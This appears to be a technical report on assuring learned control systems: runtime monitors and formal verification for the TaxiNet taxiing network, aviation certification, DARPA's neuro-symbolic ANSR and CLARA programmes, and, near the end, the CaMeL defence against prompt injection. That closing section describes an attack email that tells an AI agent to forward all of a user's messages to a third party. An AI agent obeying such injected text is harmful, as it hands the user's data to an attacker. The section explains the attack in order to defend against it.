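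For a complicated vehicle, a formula for *h* may be hard to find. The monitor can instead simulate the backup from the current state and check that it ends somewhere safe. Either way, the guarantee depends on the model of the vehicle. If a wet surface reduces the braking rate to 2.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 20 metres to stop instead of 10, and a monitor that assumes dry tarmac will act too late.

### Monitors for a taxiing aircraft

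A team at Collins Aerospace, a supplier of aircraft systems, added runtime assurance to TaxiNet. The network was responsible only for performance, while conventional programs independently estimated the cross-track error (Cofer, 2020, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*).

The preferred estimate came from adding up velocities measured by GPS. If GPS was missing or less accurate, the system used a computer-vision program that found the centreline by detecting edges and patterns, without machine learning. If both were unavailable, it relied on inertial sensors, which measure acceleration. A selector continually chose the source with the highest confidence.

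A contingency manager then issued one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. It based the command on where the aircraft was and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft has to stop less often. The team generated the code for the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that the code was correct. The proofs cover the decision logic but not the accuracy of the sensor estimates.

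To test the system, the team deliberately trained the network badly. One version was trained only on morning images and tested at four in the afternoon. Another was trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon. In both demonstrations, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report how often the monitors failed or intervened unnecessarily, so the demonstrations show that the design can work but not how reliable it is.

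DARPA reports further tests on a small real aircraft. When someone obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the system stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. It also detected obstacles and steered around them. The programme's manager said the technology still needed to cover hazards better and be more robust to changes in the environment before real-world use.

### Searching for failures in a simulator

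Fremont and colleagues looked for conditions in which TaxiNet itself fails. Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network without telling them which images it was trained on, so they could not know its gaps in advance. They used a flight simulator to vary the time of day, clouds, and rain, and to start the aircraft up to 8 metres off the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

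TaxiNet met this requirement in only 55.2% of over 4,000 random runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%. When the team repeated the failed runs with the true position instead of the network's estimates, all of them succeeded. The fault therefore lay in the network's perception, not in the steering controller.

The team plotted the results and found that the network did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also steered the aircraft completely off the runway near an intersection with another runway, where the painted lines disappeared. On clear afternoons its performance fluctuated, and the team suspected that the aircraft's shadow was the cause, since it moves across the image as the sun goes down. When they simulated the same afternoon without shadows, the fluctuations stopped.

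The team then trained new versions on the same number of images as the original.

| Version | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random, varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with more images of the difficult stretches | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version did better at the intersection but worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In a separate experiment, the team added more pictures of the intersection to the training images of the 82% version, and the success rate dropped to 73%. Retraining to fix one failure can therefore cause others elsewhere, as the first section described.

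Fremont and colleagues acknowledge that a 14% failure rate is too high for a safety-critical system. Their method would not have produced a guarantee even if every run had succeeded. By the 3/*n* rule, 4,000 runs without a failure would support a claim of at most one failure in about 1,300 runs, and only if the simulator's images and mix of conditions matched those of a real airfield.

*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) examines the same question more systematically. It computed which states on a grid of about a million would lead the aircraft off the runway, and compared the result with that for perfect perception. Errors in vision added most of the unsafe states near the runway's edges. They also made the unsafe region lopsided, whereas it was symmetrical with perfect perception. The camera's position may contribute to this asymmetry,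 as Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest it as a reason why TaxiNet does better when the aircraft is heading left.

### A proof over generated images

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021; not the Katz of Reluplex) obtained a proof by replacing the camera with a second neural network. This network, the generator, takes the aircraft's position and heading and produces a matching picture of the runway, which becomes the input to the control network. The combined network takes only four numbers, few enough for verifiers to handle: *p*, *θ*, and two that represent other variation, such as where the dashes of the centreline fall in the image.

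The control network in this study was much smaller than Boeing's. It estimated *p* and *θ* from greyscale images of 8 × 16 pixels, and a simple rule used these estimates to steer a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s. The rule set the steering angle to −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ* degrees, so an aircraft 8 metres off the centreline and parallel to it would steer back at about 6 degrees.

The team trained the generator on 10,000 simulated images. They divided the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each covering about 17 centimetres of position and half a degree of heading. For each cell, a verifier calculated the lowest and highest steering angles that any generated image could cause. The team then used the equations of motion to work out from this range which cells the aircraft could reach in the next time step.

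To prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, the program marked every cell more than 10 metres from the centreline as unsafe. It then marked every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one, and repeated this until there were no new cells to mark. The unmarked cells are guaranteed safe. They include every position on the runway when the heading error is reasonably small. A marked cell may still be safe, because the calculation overestimates where the aircraft can go.

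The program also calculated forwards from all runway positions and all heading errors below 10 degrees. After 16 seconds, the set of reachable cells had shrunk to a small region near the centreline and no longer changed. In the model, every aircraft that starts within these limits therefore ends up near the centreline and stays there.

The proof holds only for images that the generator can produce. The training images came from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. The proof therefore does not cover the kinds of shadow and intersection that made TaxiNet fail. The team also restricted the two extra inputs to between −0.8 and 0.8 instead of −1 and 1, because the generator produced faulty images near the ends of the wider range.

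The team checked how well the generator covered its training data by calculating the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. For the generator they chose, the worst mismatch was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. This is useful evidence that the generator covers the training images, but a real camera produces images outside that set.

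Later work has made the calculation more precise but still relies on this assumption. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes analysing several parts of the loop, or two time steps, at once. This preserves relationships between quantities that are lost when each part or step is analysed separately, like the link between the two occurrences of *x* in the verifier example. In one taxiing test with larger cells, only the two-step analysis could prove the aircraft safe at 3 seconds.

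### Error rates in place of images

Păsăreanu and colleagues modelled the camera and network as a source of random errors, without modelling the images. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images from Boeing and counted how often it gave each answer for each true position. To keep the model small, they sorted positions into five classes and headings into three (straight, left and right). When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network classified the heading correctly 67.5% of the time, as left 30.4% of the time and as right 2.1%.

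They combined these rates with simple models of the controller and the aircraft into a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. A program called a probabilistic model checker then computed the chance that the aircraft would ever leave the taxiway or turn too far within a given number of steps. For 30 steps, this took less than a tenth of a second. The size of the network doesn't affect the computation, because the model contains only the network's error rates.

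According to the published rates, an aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight ahead has a 27% chance of receiving a needless command to turn right. If it does, it has a 3.7% chance of receiving another, which in this model takes it past 35 degrees. The chance of failure within two steps is therefore 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%. This figure is very high partly because the model is so coarse that two turns in the same direction count as a failure.

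The team also added a check on the network's internal values. Using a separate set of images, they had found patterns of activity that occurred only when the network was wrong by more than a metre or 5 degrees. If a new image produces one of these patterns, the system discards it and takes another. It aborts after ten discarded images in a row. The check passed 82.1% of the images. Among those, 76% of heading classes were correct, up from 70% without the check, and the two-step failure chance in the calculation above falls to about 0.4%.

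These probabilities assume that the images are a representative sample and that conditions stay the same. The model also treats errors in successive steps as independent. A shadow that confuses the network in one image will probably confuse it in the next, so real errors come in runs, which are more likely than isolated errors to take an aircraft off a taxiway. Images can also fail the check in runs. If each image had an independent 17.9% chance of failing, ten failures in a row would occur about three times in a hundred million, but a dirty lens could cause ten in a row.

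Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. The team calculated confidence intervals for the failure probabilities, but could not get beyond four steps within two hours. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly addresses the problem of changing conditions. It divides Boeing's images into bright and dark ones, estimates error rates separately, and analyses 20 steps in each condition.

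*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead derives the conditions that the network's estimates must satisfy for the rest of the system to remain safe. The derivation requires no assumptions about images, but someone still has to show that the network meets these conditions or check them during operation.

### Certificates that a network proposes

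For a vehicle with few state variables, engineers can sometimes find a certificate by hand. One kind is a Lyapunov function *V*(*x*), which is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and never rises as the system moves. If *V* falls whenever the system is away from the desired state, it also proves that the system converges to that state.

The steering rule of Katz and colleagues has a simple Lyapunov function if the estimates it receives are perfect and angles are small. At 5 m/s, with 5 metres between the front and rear wheels, *p* changes at 0.087*θ* metres per second and *θ* at −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ* degrees per second. Take *V* = 0.74*p*² + 0.087*θ*². Its rate of change is 2(0.74*p*)(0.087*θ*) + 2(0.087*θ*)(−0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*). The *pθ* terms cancel, leaving −0.077*θ*², so *V* never rises.

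At the runway's edge, where *p* = 10, *V* is at least 74. An aircraft that starts with *V* below 74 therefore can never reach the edge, and *h* = 74 − *V* is a barrier function. For example, an aircraft 9 metres from the centreline and pointing 12 degrees outwards has a *V* of 72.5, so it will turn back before it reaches the edge.

Errors in perception can invalidate this certificate. If a misreading adds δ degrees to the steering angle, *V* changes at the rate 0.174*θ*δ − 0.077*θ*². It rises when δ has the same sign as *θ* and is larger in magnitude than 0.44*θ*. On Păsăreanu and colleagues' images, TaxiNet's estimates of *p* were wrong by 1.2 metres on average. An error of that size would change this controller's steering angle by 0.9 degrees, enough to make *V* rise at heading errors below about 2 degrees. To prove safety, engineers would need a bound on the misreadings, and nobody knows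 how to prove one for camera images.

When there is no obvious formula for *V* or *h*, developers can train a neural network to represent it. Training reduces violations of the conditions at sampled states. A verifier then searches the whole region for a state that violates them. If it finds one, the developers add that state to the training data and train again. If it proves that none exists, the learned function is a certificate, however it was trained. Verification is the difficult part, and it quickly grows harder as the number of state variables increases. A grid with 128 divisions per variable has 16,384 cells for two variables and over 4 trillion for six.

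### The competition for neural control systems

Researchers compare tools for whole control loops in an annual competition, ARCH-COMP. The tools mostly compute which states a system can reach over time and do not need a certificate. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) tested five tools on 12 benchmarks. The results were similar to the previous year's, but two tools ran slightly faster on some benchmarks.

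The problems are small compared with a camera system. In one, the six state variables are the position, speed and acceleration of a car and of the car in front. The controller has five layers of 20 units. The tools must show that the rear car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the front car suddenly slows. Two others, a cart on a spring and a simple model of a steered car, have four state variables each. The ranges of starting conditions are also narrow. In the steered-car problem, each variable starts within a range no more than 0.05 wide.

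A disagreement between the tools shows how much a proof depends on the environment model. Digital controllers update their command at intervals and hold it in between. The tool immrax instead modeled the network as updating continuously, and its results differed from those of the other tools on two benchmarks, a pendulum and an attitude control problem. Its proof would therefore cover a different system from a controller that updates at intervals.

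In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) applied four tools to the same 12 benchmarks. They name closed-loop verification and very large networks as remaining challenges.

### How aviation authorities could approve a learned component

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires evidence that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. Developers derive tests from the requirements and then look for code that no test has run, since it may contain an unintended function. This reveals little about a neural network, because the same few multiply and add instructions run for every image and the behaviour depends on the weights. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) concludes that current methods cannot certify such components.

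The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a process called learning assurance to fill this gap. The process extends the V-model into a W. Developers first define the operating domain and set requirements for the data, which must represent that domain. They train the network and verify it on data kept separate from training. Then they convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour. EASA's first guidance, from 2021, covered only applications that assist a human. In November 2025, the agency published a first proposal for detailed rules on trustworthy AI in aviation. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been developing a joint process standard, known as ARP6983 and ED-324.

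Learning assurance improves the evidence about a network but does not prove how it will behave on every image. Runtime assurance is another approach, and unmanned aircraft already have a standard for it, ASTM F3269. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include staff of Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describe work on the standard's second revision. According to Cofer, the goal is for the FAA to accept the runtime monitors as sufficient, so that developers can improve the learned function without recertifying the whole vehicle.

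Păsăreanu and colleagues present their analysis as a possible step towards the quantitative evidence needed for future certification, but none of this work amounts to approval of a camera system like TaxiNet.

### Needless stops, shared sensors and missions that cannot stop

Every monitor sometimes intervenes when nothing is wrong. A monitor that makes one decision a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 decisions will stop the aircraft about once every 2.8 hours of taxiing. An aircraft stopped on an active runway is itself a hazard, so Cofer's team required the system to minimize unnecessary stops. Păsăreanu and colleagues' check discarded 1,983 images, but according to their tables, the network had classified the heading correctly in 840 of them. Some of those 840 estimates may still have been wrong by more than 5 degrees, because the classes are wide. A stricter check would discard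 more bad images but also more good ones.

The backup is also only as reliable as the monitor's sensors. If GPS fails, the vision program may take over, but fog can make both it and the network fail at the same time. Inertial sensors work in fog, but their errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration shifts the estimated position by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 18 metres after a minute. After a minute without GPS or a visible centreline, the monitor could no longer determine whether the aircraft was on the taxiway, and the only defensible command would be to halt.

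Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. For taxiing they can, because a GPS position is enough. Without such a measurement, the monitor has to check the vision system's own output. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method from GPS receivers, which compare more satellite signals than they need and raise an alarm if the signals disagree. In the landing system, a network locates several features in the image and estimates the uncertainty of each. The monitor then checks whether the features are consistent with a single aircraft position. It can detect one misplaced feature, but if the network shifts all of them in the same way, they may still agree on a wrong position.

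Taxiing suits runtime assurance because a stationary aircraft is usually safe. An aircraft taking off at 70 m/s that can brake at 3 m/s² needs over 800 metres to stop. Once less runway than that remains, stopping would cause an accident, so the backup must be able to fly the aircraft. An aircraft coming in to land can abandon the landing and go around, but only while it has fuel. Cofer lists both decisions among the further problems for the programme. Hobbs and colleagues accept that runtime assurance does not suit every system, and they think it should add to confidence in the primary controller rather than replace it.

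## DARPA's ANSR and CLARA: combining learning with logical rules

A monitor can stop a taxiing aircraft when its camera-based neural network fails, but an aircraft that keeps stopping doesn't complete its mission. DARPA's *ANSR*, a description of the agency's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme, gives this as one reason not to rely on runtime assurance alone. It adds that engineers can repair a faulty network only by retraining it, which may not remove the fault. ANSR and a later programme, CLARA, therefore try to improve the learned part itself by combining it with logical rules.

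Researchers call such systems neuro-symbolic. A neural network turns raw data into statements such as "there is a red car here", and automated reasoning software uses logical rules to draw conclusions from them.

### What the two programmes set out to do

DARPA chose the ANSR teams in 2023. According to DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), the work was to begin in game-like simulations and end, after three phases, with a live exercise at military sites. In that exercise, a fully autonomous system would carry out a reconnaissance mission, building a picture of the situation and deciding where to move while staying safe. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Scientist Receives $2.8M DARPA Grant to Demonstrate New AI Model* (2024) reports that one team received $2.8 million over three years.

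ANSR's hypothesis is that neural networks fail partly because they lack background knowledge and treat each observation in isolation. A person who sees a car in one video frame expects it to be nearby in the next, and not inside a wall. DARPA expects that systems able to use such knowledge will handle new situations better and provide evidence for assurance.

CLARA opened for proposals in February 2026. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, by its manager, Grosof (2026), defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability". Verifiability means that software automatically proves each output correct. Explainability means that people who are not logicians can follow the proof and correct the rules behind it. This definition is narrower than the justified confidence described in the first section, which also requires evidence that the rules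 and facts behind a proof are true.

Logical rules already work well when the facts are written down. Grosof cites his 2015 pilot, which checked compliance with Regulation W, a US Federal Reserve rule. He estimates that it was about 1,000 times faster than the mostly manual process it was compared with and raised about a hundredth as many false alarms. A drone's camera supplies pixels, so a neural network first has to turn them into facts that the rules can use.

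### How a rule can train a network

Grosof's example of a combined system is DeepProbLog, a programming language in which logical rules can use the outputs of neural networks. *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) explains that such languages use neural networks for noisy perception and logic for reasoning, and can train the whole system together.

The standard demonstration uses two images, each showing a handwritten digit. The system has to output the sum of the digits, and the training data label each pair of images with only the correct sum, not the individual digits. A network gives the probability that each image shows each possible digit. A programmer supplies the rule that if the first image shows *a* and the second shows *b*, the sum is *a* + *b*.

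Suppose the network gives the first image a 60% chance of being a 3 and 40% of being a 5, and the second a 70% chance of being a 6 and 30% of being a 4. The program multiplies the probabilities for each pair:

- 3 and 6 make 9, with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.
- 5 and 4 also make 9, with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.
- 5 and 6 make 11, with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.
- 3 and 4 make 7, with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

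Adding the two pairs that make 9 gives 54%, so the program's best answer is 9.

If the correct sum is 11, the answer is wrong, and training has to raise the 28% chance given to 11. Under the rule, it can do so only by raising the chance of a 5 in the first image (*p*₅), the chance of a 6 in the second (*p*₆), or both. The training loss is −ln(*p*₅ × *p*₆), which falls at a rate of 1/*p*₅ = 2.5 as *p*₅ rises and 1/*p*₆ = 1.4 as *p*₆ rises. The first image therefore receives the larger correction, as it should, because the network misread that image.

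A step of 0.05 times these rates would move *p*₅ from 0.40 to 0.525 and *p*₆ from 0.70 to 0.77. The probability of 11 would rise to about 40%, and that of 9 would fall to 49%. In practice, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights rather than the probabilities, but it finds the direction in the same way. After training on many pairs, the network can learn to read digits that nobody has labelled, without having to learn addition.

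### What the proof covers

The calculation from digit probabilities to sums is exact, and anyone can check it, but nothing proves that the first image shows a 5. If the network assigns a 99% probability to a 3 instead, the program will derive the wrong sum even though its logic is correct.

The same limit applies to stronger claims. Kimbrell (2026), in *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)*, describes a simulated drone that uses rules to search, spray and carry objects, and calls its decisions "guaranteed to be correct". Those decisions can be correct only relative to the rules and the information the drone has about its surroundings. One of Grosof's examples for CLARA is a rule that forbids attacking a target too close to a school bus. A weapon could provably comply with this rule and still hit a bus its detector had missed.

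Passing on probabilities instead of yes-or-no facts lets later steps account for uncertainty. For this reason, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends that the interface between a network and its rules expose uncertainty. But the probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the images given a 70% chance of being a 6 should be 6s.

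When a prospective applicant raised this problem, DARPA (2026) replied that CLARA is interested in probabilities that come with information about their reliability, such as upper and lower bounds. If *p*₅ is between 0.3 and 0.5, and *p*₆ is between 0.6 and 0.8, the chance of 11 must be between 0.18 and 0.40. The proof ensures that the rule combines the bounds correctly, but the bounds on the network's own output still have to come from tests.

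### Right answers from wrong concepts

Training through a rule can also teach the network the wrong thing. Suppose the two images really show a 5 and a 4, and the network gives the same probabilities as before. The correct sum is 9, but 3 and 6 also make 9, and the network already gives those digits higher probabilities. Training on this pair would make it more confident in both mistakes.

Other pairs can correct the error. For instance, two images whose sum is 0 must both show 0. But some rules never provide enough information to identify the digits. If the rule concerns only whether the sum is even, a network could misread every digit *d* as 9 − *d*, and the system would still answer every question correctly. The two readings would add up to 18 minus the true sum, which is even exactly when the true sum is.

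Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) cites several studies of the problem, including a 2023 analysis by Marconato and colleagues. The problem matters most when engineers reuse a network under a new rule. Suppose a drone must not descend over people or water, and its network learns only from whether descending was allowed. The network could confuse people with water without breaking the rule. If operators later add a rescue rule that tells the drone to descend to people, it may descend over water instead.

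High accuracy on the original task does not rule this out, so engineers have to test the concepts separately, using images with the people and the water labelled. Training through rules was meant partly to avoid the need for such labels, although a small number may be enough to reveal a complete swap.

### Expressive rules and computing time

Two digits have 100 possible combinations, but 20 digits have 10²⁰. For addition, the program can avoid listing them all by keeping only the probability of each running total, which takes about 17,000 multiplications. Other rules do not allow this shortcut, because the answer may depend on the exact combination. Grosof lists this as a general weakness of automated reasoning, since computation may take longer when a rule language can express more.

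By his figures, a full description of 600 true-or-false statements needs a probability for each of 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations. That is more than 10¹⁸⁰ probabilities, too many for any computer to store. But if the statements fall into 60 independent clusters of ten, each cluster needs only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities, for a total of 61,440.

The saving depends on the clusters actually being independent. Suppose two supply routes belong to different clusters and each has a 10% chance of being closed. The program will calculate a 1% chance that both are closed, and every step of its proof will be valid. But if the same storms close both routes, the true chance is 10%, and a plan that needs one open route will fail ten times as often as calculated. The program will also keep the second route's chance of closure at 10% after a report that the first has closed, even though that report makes a second closure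 more likely.

Checking the assumption against data is hard because a complete table for just two clusters together has 2²⁰ entries, about a million, and few missions produce enough observations to fill it. Another applicant pointed out that the structure is often unknown or changes over time, and asked whether learning it would bring back the original problem. DARPA expects learning the structure to be one of the programme's technical challenges but does not accept that it must be intractable.

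Grosof also proposes limiting how far the software reasons. With a technique called restraint, it can give a statement the value "undefined" instead of working out whether it is true, which keeps computing time down without forcing a guess. Designers must then decide what a weapon or drone does when the answer to a safety question is "undefined". A cautious choice will interrupt the mission, much as a false alarm from a monitor does.

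### CLARA's targets and schedule

DARPA will compare the teams' systems with the state of the art, meaning the best existing system for the same task.

| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of outputs | Full, with an error rate no higher than the state of the art | Same |
| Reliability of the combined system | Better than the state of the art | Same |
| Types of component combined | At least 2, including one learned and one reasoning | At least 3, including two learned and one reasoning |
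| Computing time | Polynomial when producing answers | Polynomial in training as well |
| Training data needed | Not measured | Less than the state of the art |

Polynomial time means that a program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. This rules out the explosion to 2⁶⁰⁰, but the program can still be slow. If the number of steps grew as the sixth power of the input size, 600 statements would take about 4.7 × 10¹⁶ steps, or about a year and a half at a billion steps a second.

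The teams choose their own tasks, data and benchmarks, and independent evaluators then check them. A team can therefore pick a task that suits rules, such as one with written regulations and clean records. DARPA also plans two hackathons in which the teams face scenarios written by the evaluators, but performance in them makes up only part of one of the programme's measures. Meeting the targets would show that some tasks allow high assurance without loss of accuracy, but it would not show that reconnaissance is one of them.

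Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes two phases of 15 and 9 months, with up to $2 million per project. In an amendment to the call, DARPA (2026) set target dates of 16 June 2026 for awards and 22 June for the start, so the first phase would end in September 2027. No awards or results appear to be public yet, so everything in the table is a target.

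Other funders also treat the theory as unfinished. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) reports on a separate five-year, $7.5 million project for the US Department of Defense to find a mathematical basis for combining learning with rules.

### ANSR in simulated searches

ANSR has produced published experiments. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulator the teams used. It gives a drone both camera images and written knowledge about the mission, such as where a target is likely to be, which zones the drone must not enter, and that the target car has a white garage to its right. For the programme's first evaluation, the simulator supplied over 9,000 variations of search missions in a suburban neighbourhood, with changes in snow, fog, wind, foliage and camera noise. The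 paper does not report the teams' scores.

In *NEUSIS*, Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2024) at Monash University in Australia tested their own system in the same simulator. They gave a drone five minutes to find several cars from descriptions such as "red SUV". A language model writes short programs that call vision networks to find cars and classify their colour and type. A world model then combines the sightings and discards impossible ones, such as a car inside a wall or high above the ground. Finally, conventional optimisation software decides which areas to search and plans a path around obstacles and forbidden zones.

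The system found 61.8% of the cars, while a baseline that combined a vision-language model with a standard path planner found 29.6%. The gap in false reports was even larger. The system's F1 score, which penalises both missed cars and false reports, was 52%, compared with 4% for the baseline.

Cai and colleagues also tested the parts separately. Their perception and planning together found 40.3% of the cars. Adding the world model and an object tracker raised this to 61.8%. A version of the world model that applied only physical rules, without combining sightings over time, still reached 59.8%. This supports ANSR's hypothesis that background knowledge helps, but the world model added almost nothing when used with the baseline's planner. Cai and colleagues attribute the full system's strength to their planner's routes, which showed the cars from more directions.

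The experiment is weaker evidence for assurance. The baseline also used a symbolic planner, so the experiment did not test against a purely learned system. The drone received an exact map of all walls, trees and roads, and the team relied on accurate position data. The team does not report how many missions it ran, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. It measured how well the drone found cars, but not how often it entered a forbidden zone. The path planner avoids those zones by design, but only if the map and the drone's position are right.

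### Choosing a landing site

*Human-Inspired Neuro-Symbolic World Modeling and Logic Reasoning* (2025) and its successor, *NEUROSYMLAND* (2026), address the task of finding a place where a drone can land, which is closer to safety. The 2025 system builds a description of the ground from images and applies probabilistic rules to it. The comparison systems are learned or hybrid. *NEUROSYMLAND* reports results for 72 simulated scenes in which people had marked the safe areas. The margin in the table is the median distance in pixels to the nearest obstacles.

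| System | Scenes in which it chose a site | Safe choices | Unsafe choices | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSymLand | 72 | 61 | 11 | 120 |
| NeuroSymLand with fixed rules | 71 | 58 | 13 | 105 |
| PEACE | 72 | 57 | 15 | 84 |
| SegOpticalFlow | 63 | 53 | 10 | 159 |
| SafeUAV | 72 | 47 | 25 | 74 |
| LLMExplain | 72 | 37 | 35 | 52 |

NeuroSymLand chose a safe site most often, but its lead of four scenes over PEACE could be due to chance in a test of 72 scenes. SegOpticalFlow made one fewer unsafe choice than NeuroSymLand because it chose no site in nine scenes, and it kept further from obstacles. A drone with enough battery to look elsewhere might be safer with SegOpticalFlow, while one that has to land immediately would do better with NeuroSymLand. All the systems chose an unsafe site in at least a tenth of the scenes, far above the failure rates accepted in aviation.

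Learned systems without logical rules can do very badly at drone missions. In *ESARBench* (2026), a search-and-rescue benchmark, a multimodal model used on its own scored 8.3 overall, lower than the 9.8 for moving at random. The best system scored 13.5. These scores leave room for improvement, but the benchmark did not compare systems with and without rules, so it does not show that rules would help.

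### Is reasoning that is added on really weak?

Most companies connect a language model to separate reasoning tools. On the CLARA programme's web page, DARPA claims that such systems typically have weak assurance, but the page cites no experiment comparing them with systems that have reasoning built in. In its answers to applicants, DARPA says that the learned model in an added-on design typically sends requests to an outside reasoning system, whereas in a built-in design the model's own training and inference are based on reasoning, as in DeepProbLog.

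The criticism is justified when the learned model controls what the solver checks. Suppose a language model plans a convoy and uses a solver to check whether a bridge can carry the trucks. If it enters 30 tonnes for a 50-tonne truck, the solver will return a correct proof for the wrong weight. The model might also plan the route without using the solver at all.

Both problems disappear if the solver checks every plan before anyone can carry it out and takes the weights from the vehicle register. The solver is still a separate tool, but the language model can no longer bypass it or give it wrong weights. The geofence guard follows the same principle, which Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. If the reasoning is built into the model instead, the input can still be wrong, because a network still has to read the digits.

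Another DARPA project made good use of an added-on design. The Vanguard USA's *DARPA IMR program targets weaknesses in market designs* describes a preliminary study in which researchers modeled about 10% of Nasdaq's order processing mathematically to try to prove that the order book contains only orders that can be executed. A reasoning engine found counterexamples, and a language model suggested extra assumptions so that the analysis would not stop at trivial flaws. The team then repaired the model by banning an unusual use of one order type, and proved the property for the repaired version.

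The reasoning engine produced the proof, so the proof did not depend on trusting the language model. But each extra assumption excludes some cases, so people have to check that those cases cannot occur in the real market. The proof also does not cover the 90% of order processing that the researchers did not model.

NEUSIS also seems closer to the added-on design. Its vision networks were not trained through the world model's rules. The world model only received their output, yet its rules improved the results considerably. Assurance depends on whether the learned part can bypass the check and whether the check's inputs are reliable. DeepProbLog's approach has a different advantage in that it can train a network when nobody has labelled the concepts.

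### Who writes the rules, and who keeps them current

Rules are easy to change one at a time. An operator who wants to close another block of airspace can add a line, whereas a network might need new examples and retraining. Kimbrell names this as a benefit of the rule-based drone. Writing a complete set of rules is much harder. The Nasdaq researchers modelled a tenth of one system by hand, and a person had to help construct NeuroSymLand's rules.

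Rules that are sensible on their own can also conflict. For example, "return to base when the battery is low" conflicts with "never enter a forbidden zone" when the only way back is through the zone. A set of 200 rules has 19,900 pairs that might conflict. Software can search for contradictions, but people have to decide which rule takes priority.

The concepts also change. If engineers retrain a network so that "vehicle" includes bicycles, every rule about vehicles changes meaning without anyone editing it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* therefore recommends giving the interface between network and rules its own version number, updated whenever the model, its training data or its operating domain changes.

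CLARA allows teams to learn the rules from data, which would save much of the work of writing them by hand. But a learned rule can reflect a coincidence. If the training flights avoided a school on weekdays and nobody flew at weekends, the data would fit both a rule that drones must always stay away from the school and a rule that they must do so only on weekdays. The software might learn either one, and a proof that the drone obeys it would not show that it is the rule the operators want. But a person can read the learned rule and correct it.

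## CaMeL: a language-model agent that restricts where data can flow

CaMeL is a design for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as email, files or a bank account. It is meant to stop attackers from taking over an agent through the text it reads. A language model plans the work, but a conventional program decides whether each action may go ahead. As in the convoy example of the previous section, the learned part cannot bypass the check.

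### Prompt injection

An agent that summarises a user's emails has to read messages that anyone can send. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of an email that tells an agent to forward all of its user's messages to a third party. If the agent obeys, the sender has used the user's access to steal the messages. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

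It works because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the email as one sequence of text. Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. For instance, the survey aircraft's guard program reads its position as a number, which cannot change the program's instructions. Developers can train a language model to give some parts of its text more authority than others, but training only makes this behavior more likely and does not guarantee it.

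Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, review the usual defences. Training a model to ignore instructions in data, or filtering the data for suspicious text, makes attacks harder but doesn't guarantee that they fail. Asking the user to confirm each action could work in theory, but tired users approve unsafe ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect prompt injection to be hard to solve, as adversarial examples in images remain unsolved after more than a decade. They therefore favour systems that stay secure even when an attacker manipulates the model.

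### Two models and an interpreter

Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, in March 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. The name stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". They built on a pattern from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, which separates the model that acts from the model that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe CaMeL's three parts:

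- The privileged model sees the user's request but no untrusted data. It turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
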